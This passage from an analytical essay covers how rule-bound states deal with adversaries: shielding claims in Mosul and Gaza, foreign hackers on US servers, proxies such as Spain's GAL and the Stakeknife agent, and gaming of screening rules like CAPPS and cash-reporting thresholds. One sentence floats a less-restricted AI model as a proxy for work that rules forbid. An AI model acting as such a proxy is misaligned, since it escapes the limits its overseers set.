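UNAMI recorded at least 2,521 civilian deaths in the battle for Mosul, most of them caused by Islamic State attacks, according to UN News' *UN report concludes ISIL committed 'international crimes' during Mosul battle* (2017). The Associated Press used morgue lists and several databases to put the total at 9,000 to 11,000. It attributed about a third to Iraqi and coalition bombardment and another third to the Islamic State, and could not assign the rest. The coalition had acknowledged 326 deaths. Amnesty International UK's *Associated Press figures on Mosul deaths are horrifying* blamed many of the newly reported deaths on disproportionate coalition and Iraqi attacks.

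Lafta, Al-Nuaimi and Burnham had doctors interview 1,202 households for *Injury and death during the ISIS occupation of Mosul and its liberation* (2018). The households reported 505 violent deaths since June 2014, including 201 from air strikes, 172 from explosions and 86 from gunshots. The survey missed families that had died or fled, and it doesn't show which side caused each explosion.

The UN's count is probably the weakest guide to each side's share. UNAMI called it an absolute minimum and separately listed 1,642 civilians whose remains rescuers dug from the rubble. Investigators can more easily miss a family under a collapsed house than a public execution, so the UN probably undercounted deaths from air strikes. The Associated Press figures suggest that each side killed at least about 3,000 people.

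The Islamic State lost the city despite using civilians as shields. This tactic may have lengthened the battle, in which 1,200 to 1,500 members of the Iraqi forces died, but nobody has estimated by how much.

### Hospitals in Gaza

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed Palestinian movement that governed Gaza, led an attack on Israel that killed about 1,200 people. Israel's military response killed tens of thousands of Palestinians and wrecked most of Gaza's hospitals. The Jerusalem Post reported the Israeli army's repeated claim that Hamas used hospitals as command centres, and published an army photograph of weapons the army said it had found at Kamal Adwan Hospital in December 2024.

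The best-documented case is al-Shifa, Gaza's largest hospital. Israel released security camera footage of gunmen bringing hostages there on 7 October 2023, and its troops later found a tunnel under the grounds. In January 2024 American newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies believed Hamas had used the complex to direct some of its forces, store some weapons and hold a few hostages. But Israel had called al-Shifa a major Hamas headquarters, and The Washington Post concluded in December 2023 that the published evidence did not show this, because none of the five hospital buildings the army had named appeared to connect to the tunnels.

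*Attacks on hospitals during the escalation of hostilities in Gaza* (2024), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), documented at least 136 strikes on 27 hospitals and 12 other medical facilities in the first nine months of the war, the BBC reported. By the end of June 2024, 22 of Gaza's 38 hospitals had stopped functioning, according to the Palestinian health ministry. A spokesman quoted in the UN's *OHCHR / Gaza Hospitals Report* (2024) said that the army had probably used 2,000-pound bombs in densely populated areas, and that his office had verified the precise targeting of people inside hospitals.

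The office also called Israel's claims about military use "vague and broad" and said that public information appeared to contradict some of them, according to Al-Monitor's *Gaza healthcare nearing total collapse due to Israeli strikes* (2024). Israel rejected the findings in an 11-page reply. It accused the office of dismissing well-documented evidence and being obsessed with vilifying Israel, VOA (2024) reported. In October 2024, a separate UN commission of inquiry had accused Israel of a concerted policy to destroy Gaza's health system, which Israel also denied.

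The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Evidence that Hamas used al-Shifa in October 2023 may show that the hospital could lose its protection then, but not that fighters were still there weeks later, that they used any other hospital, or that a particular bomb was proportionate. Israel may have good reason to keep some intelligence secret, since publishing it can expose an informant. But secret evidence can't persuade people who distrust the army, so it does little to reduce the outrage that Hamas may benefit from.

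Israel also became willing to accept more civilian deaths. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike. A higher limit should have made each civilian less useful as cover, yet Israel continued to accuse Hamas of hiding among them. Hamas may have wanted the deaths, as the Islamic State apparently did in Mosul. But Gaza is small, crowded and closed, so Hamas fighters would often have been near civilians whatever they intended. Israel ordered people to leave areas it planned to attack, but most could not leave Gaza, and hospitals could not safely move all their patients.

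The duty to warn a hospital slows an attack, but it can prevent a mistake. In August 2025 Israeli forces shelled Nasser Hospital in southern Gaza, killing at least 20 people, five of them journalists. The army said its troops had seen a camera that Hamas was using to watch them, which would have been an act harmful to the enemy. Reuters later reported that the camera was its own. If the army had warned the hospital first, the staff could have explained this.

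#### Accusations that excuse civilian deaths

Neve Gordon and Nicola Perugini object that an army can use the accusation of shielding to excuse the deaths it causes. In a city, almost everyone lives near something an army might attack, so an army can describe a whole neighbourhood as human shields even if no one has moved a person or a weapon there. In "'Hospital Shields' and the Limits of International Law" (2019), they argued that the law's exceptions give armies a ready justification for bombing hospitals, and that hospitals should be absolutely immune.

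The legal scholar Yishai Beer replied in the same journal that absolute immunity would damage the laws of war instead of saving the injured. The formula supports him on one point, because absolute immunity sets T at zero and makes a hospital the best possible place for a headquarters. Evidence from Mosul also shows that the accusation is sometimes true.

Gordon and Perugini are more convincing about how armies defend themselves in public. After the Associated Press published its count for Mosul, a coalition spokesman said it was "simply irresponsible" to focus criticism on deaths the coalition had caused inadvertently. He argued that the war had prevented years of further suffering under the Islamic State. Even if he was right, this does not show that any particular strike was proportionate. An army that accuses its enemy of shielding should say who moved which people or weapons, and when,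 and should still justify the harm it expected to cause.

False accusations may also endanger other hospitals. The ICRC warns that when fighters misuse one hospital, soldiers come to distrust others. A false accusation could have the same effect if soldiers believe it.

### Foreign hackers on American machines

Foreign hackers can get similar cover from computers inside the United States. In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and said the hackers had broken into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Early in 2021, hackers linked to China exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. According to testimony to the House Appropriations Committee (2021), both groups purposely used American infrastructure for their attacks.

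Foreign hackers have good reason to work through American servers. The NSA is probably the government agency best able to watch them, but by law it collects intelligence only abroad, Michigan Public (2021) reported. A hacker in Moscow who rents a server in Virginia can make his traffic look like that of an American business. The FBI can investigate the server, but it generally needs a warrant to read what passes through it. General Paul Nakasone, the NSA's director, told Congress that hackers can rent an American connection, use it and shut it down before investigators get a warrant, according to CyberScoop's *US lacks visibility into digital espionage at home, NSA boss says*.

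Nakasone described the problem to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021) as a "blind spot". His complaint was that "we can't see all of the dots", whereas in 2001 the FBI and CIA had failed to connect information they already held. He still said his powers were "rightly" limited to operations abroad. The Record's *NSA director says U.S. has a blind spot for detecting attacks* (2021) noted that he did not ask for authority to track foreign hackers inside the United States. Giving the NSA that authority would have revived the fear of domestic spying that led Congress to pass FISA.

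The limit on the NSA was a legal rule, unlike much of what FBI staff believed about the wall. It probably made the hackers harder to follow, but it is a poor explanation for why they went unnoticed for months. The organisations the hackers had broken into could lawfully inspect their own networks, and most saw nothing wrong. The government could also lawfully monitor traffic to and from federal civilian agencies with a system called EINSTEIN, but it looked mainly for known threats, so it missed new malicious code in an update from a trusted supplier. A private security company, FireEye, discovered the SolarWinds intrusion in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network.

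Poor cooperation between companies and the government made matters worse. Nakasone told the senators that companies faced "legal barriers and disincentives" to sharing information. The 2015 information-sharing act already protected them from some lawsuits but did not require them to report breaches, and a company might keep quiet to avoid embarrassment or because a contract required secrecy. FBI director Christopher Wray said companies needed to come forward promptly every time, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee press release.

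The government's main responses left the limit on the NSA in place and tried to get more information from companies. The NSA had opened a centre for working with companies in December 2020, according to the U.S. Army's *Nakasone says US works to stay ahead of cybersecurity curve*. In May 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to remove contract terms that stopped their technology suppliers from reporting threats, and to keep better records of activity on their own networks. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks within 72 hours. The requirement would take effect once officials had written the detailed rules.

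A more direct remedy would make it harder to rent the servers. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department did not propose detailed rules until January 2024. Identity checks would make renting riskier for hackers without letting the NSA read Americans' traffic, but hackers can also hijack other people's machines. Chinese hackers had hijacked American home routers in 2023, when a court let the FBI remove the malware from them.

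## Leaving the dirty work to proxies

A rule-bound defender can try to offset the disadvantage of its rules by using a proxy to do what they forbid. A proxy is an outside group, firm or tool that acts for the defender under looser limits. In the 1980s Spanish officials hired gangsters to shoot Basque separatists in France, while the British army paid a member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) who took part in abducting and killing suspected informers. Governments have also used militias and foreign jailers as proxies. In cyber defence, the proxy might be a licensed private hacker or an AI model with fewer restrictions.

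### What a state gains and risks

The main attraction of proxies is deniability. If a hired gunman shoots a man in another country, ministers can claim they knew nothing. A proxy can also act quickly because he needs no warrant. And he may be able to do things that no official could. For example, an English soldier could not have joined an IRA unit in Belfast, however well trained he was.

A state uses a proxy to regain the effectiveness it loses by following its rules, while keeping the support that following them brings. This works only while people believe the state is following its own rules.

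Economists call the difficulty with such arrangements the principal-agent problem. The agent who does the job has different aims from the principal who wants it done, and the principal can't see everything the agent does. A hired killer, for example, may care more about the money than about killing the right person. An ordinary employer can inspect the work, withhold pay or go to court, but a state that has hired a killer can hardly do any of this. Inspecting his work leaves records that lead back to the state, and prosecuting him gives him a reason to tell the court who paid him.

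Deniability also becomes harder to maintain as a government runs more secret operations. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators have a 5% chance of tracing each one to the government. The chance that they trace none of twenty operations is then about 36%.

### Spain's hired gunmen

ETA, the armed Basque separatist group, killed more than 90 people in 1980. Many of its members lived across the border in south-western France, where Spanish police had no authority. France had long treated them as political refugees and did not extradite them. From 1983 to 1987, a group calling itself the Antiterrorist Liberation Groups (GAL) attacked them there. Spanish trials later showed that police officers and senior officials had organised attacks and kidnappings in its name and used secret interior ministry funds.

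In October 1983 Spanish police kidnapped José Antonio Lasa and José Ignacio Zabala, two young Basques they believed to be in ETA, from the French town of Bayonne. The police took the two men to a government-owned house in San Sebastián, tortured them and killed them. The organisers used French criminals and Portuguese mercenaries for many later attacks. In September 1985 gunmen killed four ETA members at the Monbar Hotel in Bayonne.

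Other attacks hit the wrong people. In December 1983 kidnappers looking for an ETA member seized Segundo Marey, a salesman with no link to the group. The officials in charge soon learned of the mistake but held him for ten days anyway, partly to press France to free some Spanish policemen it had arrested. By the usual count the GAL killed 27 people. About a third of them had no connection to ETA, including a railway worker, a shepherd and a sixteen-year-old girl. Gunmen also fired into bars that Basque refugees used, which was easier than finding a particular man but more likely to hit the wrong person.

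In 1991 a Spanish court convicted two police officers, José Amedo and Michel Domínguez, of recruiting mercenaries for the GAL. They kept quiet about their superiors until late 1994, when they began cooperating with an investigating judge and said the interior ministry had been paying for their silence. In 1998 the Supreme Court sentenced José Barrionuevo, the interior minister at the time of the attacks, and his security chief Rafael Vera to ten years in prison for the Marey kidnapping and misuse of public money. The government partly pardoned both within months. In 2000 a court sentenced Enrique Rodríguez Galindo, a Civil Guard general, to 71 years for the murders of Lasa and Zabala. The prime minister, Felipe González, denied any involvement, and prosecutors never charged him.

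#### Did it work?

The best argument for the GAL is that it made France cooperate. In September 1984 France extradited ETA suspects to Spain for the first time, and from 1986 it expelled many more, handing them directly to Spanish police. The GAL's attacks almost stopped early in 1986, as one would expect if Spain had got what it wanted.

But France had other reasons to change its policy. Spain joined the European Community in January 1986, and a conservative government that was tougher on terrorism took office in Paris two months later. The killings may have made the refugees more of a nuisance to France, but the timing can't show how much this mattered. ETA did not become less deadly in these years. It killed at least 30 people each year from 1984 to 1986 and about 50 in 1987.

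In *Dirty War, Clean Hands* (2001), the Irish journalist Paddy Woodworth argued that the GAL helped ETA by persuading a new generation of Basques that democratic Spain was no better than Franco's dictatorship. This is plausible, since Lasa and Zabala became martyrs to ETA's supporters, but nobody has counted how many people joined because of the GAL. The scandal more clearly hurt the government, since it contributed to the Socialists' defeat in the 1996 election, long after any benefit from the killings had passed.

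### The British army's agent in the IRA

Spanish officials wanted their proxies to kill, whereas the British army wanted information from an IRA member it code-named Stakeknife. The army let him take part in serious crimes so that he could keep supplying it. Many people believe Stakeknife was Freddie Scappaticci, a Belfast man who denied it and died in 2023. The British government has refused to confirm or deny that he was the agent.

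The British army recruited an agent code-named Stakeknife in the late 1970s. He worked in the IRA's Internal Security Unit, which interrogated suspected informers and killed those it judged guilty. Operation Kenova (2025), the final report of a nine-year police investigation, reports that the army gave him a dedicated team and a telephone line that soldiers answered day and night. His handlers met him about once a week. Investigators recovered 3,517 reports containing his information.

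They also sent prosecutors files that implicated him in 14 murders and the abduction of 15 other people, according to Operation Kenova's own *Final Report*. The files named 16 serving or former members of the security forces as suspects. Prosecutors brought no charges in any of these cases, partly because the original records of his meetings with handlers were missing.

#### Lives saved and lost

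Jon Boutcher, who led the Stakeknife investigation until 2023, rejected the belief among some members of the security forces that Stakeknife had saved hundreds of lives. His interim report, *Operation Kenova Northern Ireland ‘Stakeknife’ Legacy Investigation* (Boutcher, 2024), traced the claim to the Force Research Unit, the army unit that handled agents. When an agent's tip led soldiers to a bomb or a gun, the unit estimated how many people the weapon could have killed and added that number to the agent's total of lives saved. But the IRA might never have used the weapon, or soldiers might have found it anyway.

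The claim was also implausible because if the army had stopped dozens of attacks that only a few IRA members knew about, the IRA would soon have worked out who was talking. Boutcher estimated that the number of identifiable people saved by Stakeknife's information was between high single figures and low double figures. He thought that keeping the agent in place had probably led to more deaths than it prevented.

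That conclusion is a judgement, not a count. Boutcher's team had reviewed about 90% of the written reports attributable to the agent, but these rarely recorded what anyone did with the information, and some warnings may not have been recorded at all. He gave no figure for the lives lost, and the 14 murders can't be used as one because the IRA might have killed many of the same people without Stakeknife. Even so, if Stakeknife had saved hundreds of lives, as has been claimed, there should be evidence of more than a dozen or so rescues.

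The case files show how protecting the army's agent in the IRA could lead to someone's death. In one case, the agent told his handlers the date and time of a planned abduction and where the IRA would hold the victim. The army told the police only after the victim had been murdered. In another, the police knew of a plan to lure a man across the Irish border for interrogation and made no attempt to warn him. Saving either man might have exposed the source, and Boutcher accepted that the security forces sometimes had no good choice. But he found that they had ways to act on information while disguising its source.

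The army marked some of Stakeknife's reports so that nobody could act on them without consulting it first. Police officers told investigators that these markings restricted what they could do, while soldiers said that using the intelligence was the police's job. As with the NSA's warnings in 2001, the markings let each side blame the other. Operation Kenova found that officials filed away information that could have saved lives.

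#### A rule nobody could follow

Home Office guidance from 1969 let police informers play only minor parts in crimes that other people had planned. It did not apply to the army, MI5 (Britain's domestic security service) or the police in Northern Ireland, and it would not have suited their work with agents inside the IRA. Membership of the IRA was itself a crime, so these agents were always breaking the law. An agent who left the room whenever other members discussed a murder would also soon have been suspected of informing.

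The army nevertheless taught its handlers that agents could not commit crimes. Boutcher called this "a charade". Police and MI5 officers asked for workable guidelines, but the government resisted for most of the 1980s, and Parliament did not pass a law on handling agents until 2000. Some army and police handlers promised agents immunity from trial, which the handlers had no power to grant.

Unlike FBI staff in 2001, the British handlers had little to fear from breaking a rule, because their superiors valued intelligence and asked few questions. The security forces never tried sensible rules for running agents while Stakeknife was most active, so we can learn little from Northern Ireland about the drawbacks of such rules.

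The lack of rules also did not give the army much control over Stakeknife. Operation Kenova concluded that neither the army nor MI5 seemed able to control him, and he once called himself "a special case". His handlers twice took him on holiday while the police wanted him for conspiracy to murder and false imprisonment, flying him out on a military aircraft and giving him military identification. His arrest would have risked exposing the handlers' conduct as well as his own.

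The problem went well beyond one man. Lord Stevens, who had led three inquiries into links between the security forces and paramilitaries, told a parliamentary committee in 2011 that all but three of the 210 people his team arrested had been agents. He said some worked for several agencies at once and were fighting each other.

#### Britain's rules today

The UK Government said in response to the final report that the agent's behaviour "should not have happened" and that agent handling had since changed. A 2021 law lets officials authorise an agent's crimes in advance if they notify a judicial commissioner. It does not expressly rule out any crime, although human rights law still applies. The law at least replaces the old pretence with a written decision that someone outside the agency can examine.

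Outside scrutiny still depends on the agency telling the truth. ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026) reports that MI5 misled judges about a neo-Nazi informer and that the government planned to tighten oversight. The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026) reports that the High Court decided in November 2026 that neither MI5 nor its staff would face contempt proceedings over the false evidence. The head of MI5 apologised again for "serious failures".

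The Independent's *Westminster committee urges Government to formally name Stakeknife* reports that a committee of MPs urged the government in early 2026 to name Stakeknife. The MPs argued that naming him would warn other agents that the state will not shield them if they go too far. Operation Kenova said that the government had already confirmed the identities of several other agents who had committed crimes, and that Kenova had seen no evidence that this frightened off recruits, which is the usual objection to naming agents.

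### Captives in foreign prisons

After September 2001 the CIA secretly moved captives to countries whose interrogators had a record of torture, such as Egypt, Syria and Morocco. This practice is known as extraordinary rendition. The Convention against Torture forbids a state to send anyone to a country where there are substantial grounds for believing they would be in danger of torture, so using a foreign jailer did not avoid the ban. American officials said they relied on promises of humane treatment, which they had little means of checking after a transfer.

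Having other governments interrogate captives also made it harder to judge what the captives said. In early 2002 the CIA sent Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, who had run a training camp in Afghanistan, to Egypt. There he claimed that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members to use chemical and biological weapons. American military intelligence analysts doubted him, but Secretary of State Colin Powell used the claim at the United Nations in February 2003 to argue for war. Al-Libi later withdrew the claim and said he had made it up to stop the Egyptians from mistreating him.

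In another case, the CIA detained the wrong man. Macedonian officers detained Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, at the end of 2003 because his name resembled that of a suspect. They held him in a hotel for 23 days and handed him to the CIA, which flew him to Afghanistan and kept him for about four months. In *El-Masri v. Macedonia* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held Macedonia responsible for what the CIA team did to him at Skopje airport, which the court called torture. It awarded him €60,000.

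The court later ruled against Poland, Lithuania and Romania for letting the CIA run secret prisons on their territory, and against Italy over the kidnapping of an Egyptian cleric, Abu Omar, in Milan. It could not rule against the United States because the United States is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The countries that helped the CIA therefore took most of the legal blame, which gives other allies a reason to refuse next time.

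The Milan kidnapping also damaged a lawful investigation. Italian police were watching Abu Omar to learn about his network when the CIA seized him in February 2003. Italian prosecutors spent years pursuing the kidnappers, and in 2009 a court convicted 23 Americans in their absence.

### Militias that work for governments

Political scientists have tried to find out whether such cases are typical. Sabine Carey, Neil Mitchell and Will Lowe built a database of pro-government militias, described in "States, the Security Sector, and the Monopoly of Violence" (2013). The database includes 332 organised, armed groups between 1981 and 2007 that supported a government or were sponsored by one but did not belong to its regular forces.

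In "The Impact of Pro-Government Militias on Human Rights Violations" (2014), Mitchell, Carey and Christopher Butler later used data of this kind to compare countries with and without informal militias. They found a higher risk of repression where governments worked with militias. They suggested that governments find militias harder to train and control than soldiers, and can use them to commit abuses while avoiding blame. The statistics can't fully separate these explanations, or rule out that the governments that set up militias were already planning repression.

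Two later studies suggest that avoiding blame matters a good deal. Carey, Mitchell and Michael Colaresi reported in 2015 that weak democracies and countries receiving aid from democracies were especially likely to have informal links with militias. Those governments have the most to lose if voters or donors see government soldiers committing abuses. In "Regulating Militias" (2015), Jessica Stanton found that militias tended to attack civilians where the regular army did too. A militia that behaves like the army is probably doing what the government wants, so its abuses are poor evidence that the government lost control.

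Stanton also found that militias were less likely to attack civilians if the government recruited them from the same community as the rebels. The best-known militia of that kind fought on the American side in Iraq.

### The Sunni tribes in Iraq

In September 2006, Sunni tribal leaders around Ramadi formed an alliance against al-Qaeda in Iraq, which had been killing their sheikhs and taking over their smuggling routes. American commanders backed the alliance and extended the arrangement to other parts of the country. By 2008 roughly 100,000 men, mostly Sunnis, belonged to the local guard forces known as the Sons of Iraq. Many had recently been shooting at American soldiers, and most now received about $300 a month.

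Violence in Iraq fell sharply in 2007, but the United States had also sent about 30,000 extra troops, and fighting between Sunnis and Shias had already emptied many mixed neighbourhoods. In "Testing the Surge" (2012), Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro tried to separate these causes using military records and interviews with 70 coalition officers. They found that violence usually fell faster once a local guard force had formed. Earlier tribal revolts against al-Qaeda had failed because too few American troops were nearby to protect the tribes. They concluded that neither the guards nor the extra troops would have been enough alone. The officers had an interest in believing that their work had succeeded, but the earlier revolts are useful evidence of what happened to similar tribes without protection.

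The United States had far more control over these men than Spain had over its gunmen. American officers recorded members' names, fingerprints and iris scans, assigned the men to checkpoints and could stop their pay. The guards mostly worked close to home, where a man who robbed or wrongly shot someone had to face the victim's relatives. Some members still extorted money or settled old scores, but because the United States had acknowledged the programme, its officers could investigate without exposing a state secret.

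The work also differed, because standing at a checkpoint and pointing out strangers is lawful. American soldiers did it badly because they didn't know the neighbourhood, so the tribes made up for missing knowledge more than for a legal limit. Their example therefore strongly supports using local allies but weakly supports hiring people to break the rules.

Local knowledge can also help a brutal force. In "Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?" (2010), Lyall compared sweeps of Chechen villages by Russian troops with similar sweeps by Chechens who fought for Russia. Rebel attacks fell by about 40% more after the Chechen sweeps. He thought the Chechen soldiers were better at identifying rebels and at making threats that villagers believed. Openness and restraint made the Iraqi guards easier to control but may not explain all of the guards' military success.

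In Iraq the state eventually proved the less reliable partner. From late 2008 the Americans handed responsibility for the guards to Iraq's Shia-led government, which had promised them jobs in the security forces or the civil service. By mid-2010 fewer than half had received one. The government also arrested some of their leaders, while al-Qaeda in Iraq hunted down others. When the group's successor, the Islamic State, seized Fallujah and Mosul in 2014, some Sunni tribes fought it, but others stayed out of the way or joined it.

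## Published screening rules and the attackers who study them

Foreign hackers who rent servers in Virginia rely on a published limit on the NSA's powers. Governments publish such limits because people are entitled to know how the state may treat them. Even a secret rule tends to become known if officials apply it the same way every day. Airport security offers the best-studied examples of how attackers can learn a rule and how a defender can announce one without helping them.

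### Learning a secret profile by trial and error

In 1997 a White House commission chaired by Vice-President Al Gore recommended that airlines use computers to pick out the few passengers who needed closer inspection. The Federal Aviation Administration and Northwest Airlines finished the first version of the Computer-Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS) the next year. When a passenger checked in, CAPPS compared his ticket purchases with a secret profile of a likely terrorist. The closest matches on each flight, between 3% and 8% of passengers, got extra scrutiny.

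To keep the profile fair, the commission also barred it from using race, religion, national origin or sex, and required the Justice Department to review it periodically. CAPPS had to select some passengers at random as well.

Two MIT students, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), argued in *Carnival Booth* that the profile's secrecy gave little protection because passengers can tell when staff have singled them out. A terrorist group could send its members on ordinary flights, unarmed, and note which of them CAPPS selected. If one member was not selected on repeated trips, the group could choose him for the attack without learning what was in the profile.

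The students then compared two ways of using the same staff. Suppose an airport can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. It can choose all of them at random, or it can let CAPPS choose 6% and pick the other 2% at random. The students assumed that a thorough search catches an armed terrorist 75% of the time and the ordinary checkpoint catches him 25% of the time. With random selection, the airport's chance of catching him is

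0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 29%.

If the group sends a member whom the profile never selects, he faces only the 2% random search:

0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.25 = 26%.

Profiling therefore does worse by three percentage points, but it does much better against an attacker who has not tested it. If the profile flags half of such attackers, the same formula gives a 51% chance of catching one. On these numbers, random selection is better overall only if nearly nine in ten attackers have found a way around the profile.

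Chakrabarti and Strauss thought any serious group would find a member the system didn't flag. They simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of profile and number of trial flights. CAPPS did worse than random selection once the group used only members who had taken four trips without being flagged. At six trips the profile was useless, and making it more accurate hardly helped. The real scores were secret, so the students had to guess their distribution.

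The commission's fairness rules had mixed effects on security. The students presumed that the profile rarely changed because the Justice Department reviewed it only occasionally, which would give attackers time to test it. But the commission also wanted random selection so that CAPPS would not single out any one group, and this was the only part of the system that trial flights could not defeat.

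#### When testing puts attackers off

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that a trial flight can also discourage an attacker. In their example, CAPPS has a 60% chance of selecting a lone terrorist for a thorough search, which stops him 85% of the time. The ordinary checkpoint stops him 20% of the time. He will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. If he attacks without a trial, he succeeds 41% of the time. If he makes a trial flight and CAPPS selects him, he learns that his chance is only 15% and gives up. He attacks in the other 40% of cases and succeeds in 80% of those, so his overall chance falls to 32%.

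This result depends on the terrorist acting alone. If two terrorists test the system and CAPPS scores them independently, there is a 64% chance that it fails to flag at least one, which raises the group's chance of success to 51%. A group of five has a 74% chance of success. Martonosi and Barnett doubted that groups have an endless supply of recruits, or that members' scores are independent, since intelligence agencies may already have connected some of them.

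Chakrabarti and Strauss recommended improving the ordinary checkpoint, because everyone passes through it. In their model, raising its detection rate from 25% to 40% increases the chance of catching a terrorist under random selection from 29% to 42.8%. Martonosi and Barnett thought a better checkpoint might help more than better profiling, but they did not recommend it as policy because they did not know the real detection rates. The September 2001 attacks partly support Chakrabarti and Strauss's advice. CAPPS flagged six of the 19 hijackers, and staff selected three more because of their travel documents, but all nine still boarded. The extra screening did not look for box cutters, so selecting more of the hijackers would probably have made no difference.

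### The $10,000 reporting threshold

American banks must tell the government when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set this threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by GAO, Congress's auditing agency. A drug dealer can read the rule and deposit $9,000 at a time, without any trial runs to find the threshold.

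In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split up transactions to avoid the report, a practice called structuring. WTOP's *If you deposit a lot of cash does your bank report it* (2021) explains that structuring is illegal even if the customer earned the money lawfully. A 1992 law, described by the Cato Institute, also provided for reports of suspicious activity. A launderer who stays below $10,000 now has to make many deposits, and a series of deposits just under the limit gives the bank a reason to report him.

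Suppose that 100 of a bank's 100,000 customers are laundering money, and that 20 of the 100 make repeated deposits just below $10,000. If one lawful customer in a thousand does the same, about 100 innocent people also show the pattern. A customer who shows it is then about 170 times as likely to be a launderer as a customer chosen at random, but five out of six such customers are still innocent.

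Suspicious-activity reports seem to be much more useful than automatic currency reports. In the 2024 fiscal year, banks and other firms filed 20.5 million currency reports and 4.7 million suspicious-activity reports, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). Yet among criminal tax investigations that began with a financial report, 89.3% started from a suspicious-activity report and only 9.2% from a currency report, the IRS (2026) found. These figures don't isolate the effect of the law against structuring, because bank staff report many other kinds of suspicious behaviour. Staff have also already judged the activity suspicious when they file such a report.

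Treating evasion as a crime can hurt innocent people. The IRS used to seize money from small businesses on suspicion of structuring alone, and the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported in 2017 that most of the owners in its sample had earned the money lawfully. Some of the burden comes from not adjusting the reporting threshold for inflation. GAO calculated that an adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% each year since 2014.

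The law against structuring works because people have to handle cash unusually to avoid the threshold. CAPPS had no equivalent defence, since a terrorist it did not flag only had to keep behaving normally.

### Announcing the odds

A defender can safely publish a rule if an attacker who knows it still can't predict what the defender will do on a given day. Game theorists study this with a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and chooses the best response.

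Suppose one guard has to protect two targets, A worth 4 and B worth 2. He stops any attack where he is standing, and the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. If the guard always stands at A, the attacker goes to B and the defender loses 2. If the guard always stands at B, the attacker goes to A and the defender loses 4.

Now suppose he stands at A with probability p. On average, the defender loses 4(1 − p) from an attack on A and 2p from an attack on B.

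| Share of time at A | Expected loss if A is the target | Expected loss if B is the target | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 2 | B |
| 75% | 1 | 1.5 | B |
| 67% | 1.33 | 1.33 | Either |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | A |
| 0% | 4 | 0 | A |

The two losses are equal, at 4/3, when p = 2/3. This is the lowest loss the guard can guarantee, and announcing the odds does not increase it, because the loss is 4/3 whichever target the attacker chooses. Choosing at random is not enough on its own, though, since a guard who tosses a fair coin each day loses 2, the same as if he always stood at A.

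If the attacker finds out where the guard is today, he attacks the other target, and the average loss rises to 8/3, which is worse than always guarding A. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes the same point about computer networks, where randomising helps only if the attacker knows the odds but not the current choice. Airlines seem to have revealed the choice in advance. *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random* discusses a warning that passengers could read their boarding-pass bar codes to learn whether they would get a full or a limited check, and suggests rolling dice at the checkpoint instead.

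Announcing a strategy can even be better than hiding it. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with the payoffs below. The first number in each pair is the leader's, and the names of the moves are arbitrary.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays down | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Up is better for the leader whatever the follower plays, so if the players move at the same time, the follower expects up and plays left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to tossing a coin, the follower does better by playing right, and the leader gets 3.5 on average.

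But the follower has to believe the announcement. Once he plays right, the leader would gain by breaking the promise and playing up every time. A defender known for keeping its own rules is more likely to be believed than one that drops them whenever convenient.

### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

Los Angeles International Airport has several roads leading in and too few police to cover them all. Its police used to open checkpoints in a fixed order and leave each one in place all day, so anyone who watched long enough could predict the next one. In August 2007 they began using a program called ARMOR to schedule the checkpoints, and in November they extended it to patrols with bomb-sniffing dogs.

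ARMOR treats the police as the leader in a Stackelberg game against several types of attacker. Experts estimate how much damage an attack at each place would do and how likely the police are to stop it. The program works out the best odds for each combination of places to guard, then uses those odds to draw a random schedule. With two checkpoints for three roads, for example, it might cover the two most important roads 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time. Officers can override the schedule, but the program warns them if their changes would make it much less effective.

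In tests using the police's estimates, three dog units on ARMOR's schedule did better than six that were equally likely to go to any terminal. This suggests that choosing the odds well could help more than doubling the staff. But the comparison assumes that the estimates are right and that attackers respond as the model predicts.

*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) examined what could be learned from ARMOR's use in the field. In January 2009, police at ARMOR checkpoints found firearms in seven stops, including one with 16 handguns and several rifles. Nobody knows how many weapons got through, or whether the old schedule would have found as many. The airport had also received more money and was running several checkpoints at once instead of one, so a simple before-and-after comparison would not isolate the program's effect.

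Switching ARMOR off on some days would give a better comparison, but the evaluators thought this impractical at best and unethical at worst. They also could not count the attackers whom the checkpoints had deterred. But they had evidence from laboratory games in which volunteers tried to steal treasure guarded by pirates. ARMOR's schedules did better than schedules with equal odds in every version, whether the players knew the pirates' strategy perfectly or not at all.

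This is good evidence that well-chosen odds are harder to exploit than equal ones, but it does little to show that the airport became safer. Two of the evaluators had helped design ARMOR. Their strongest practical argument is that ARMOR replaced a sequence any patient observer could learn.

### When to publish and when to keep secrets

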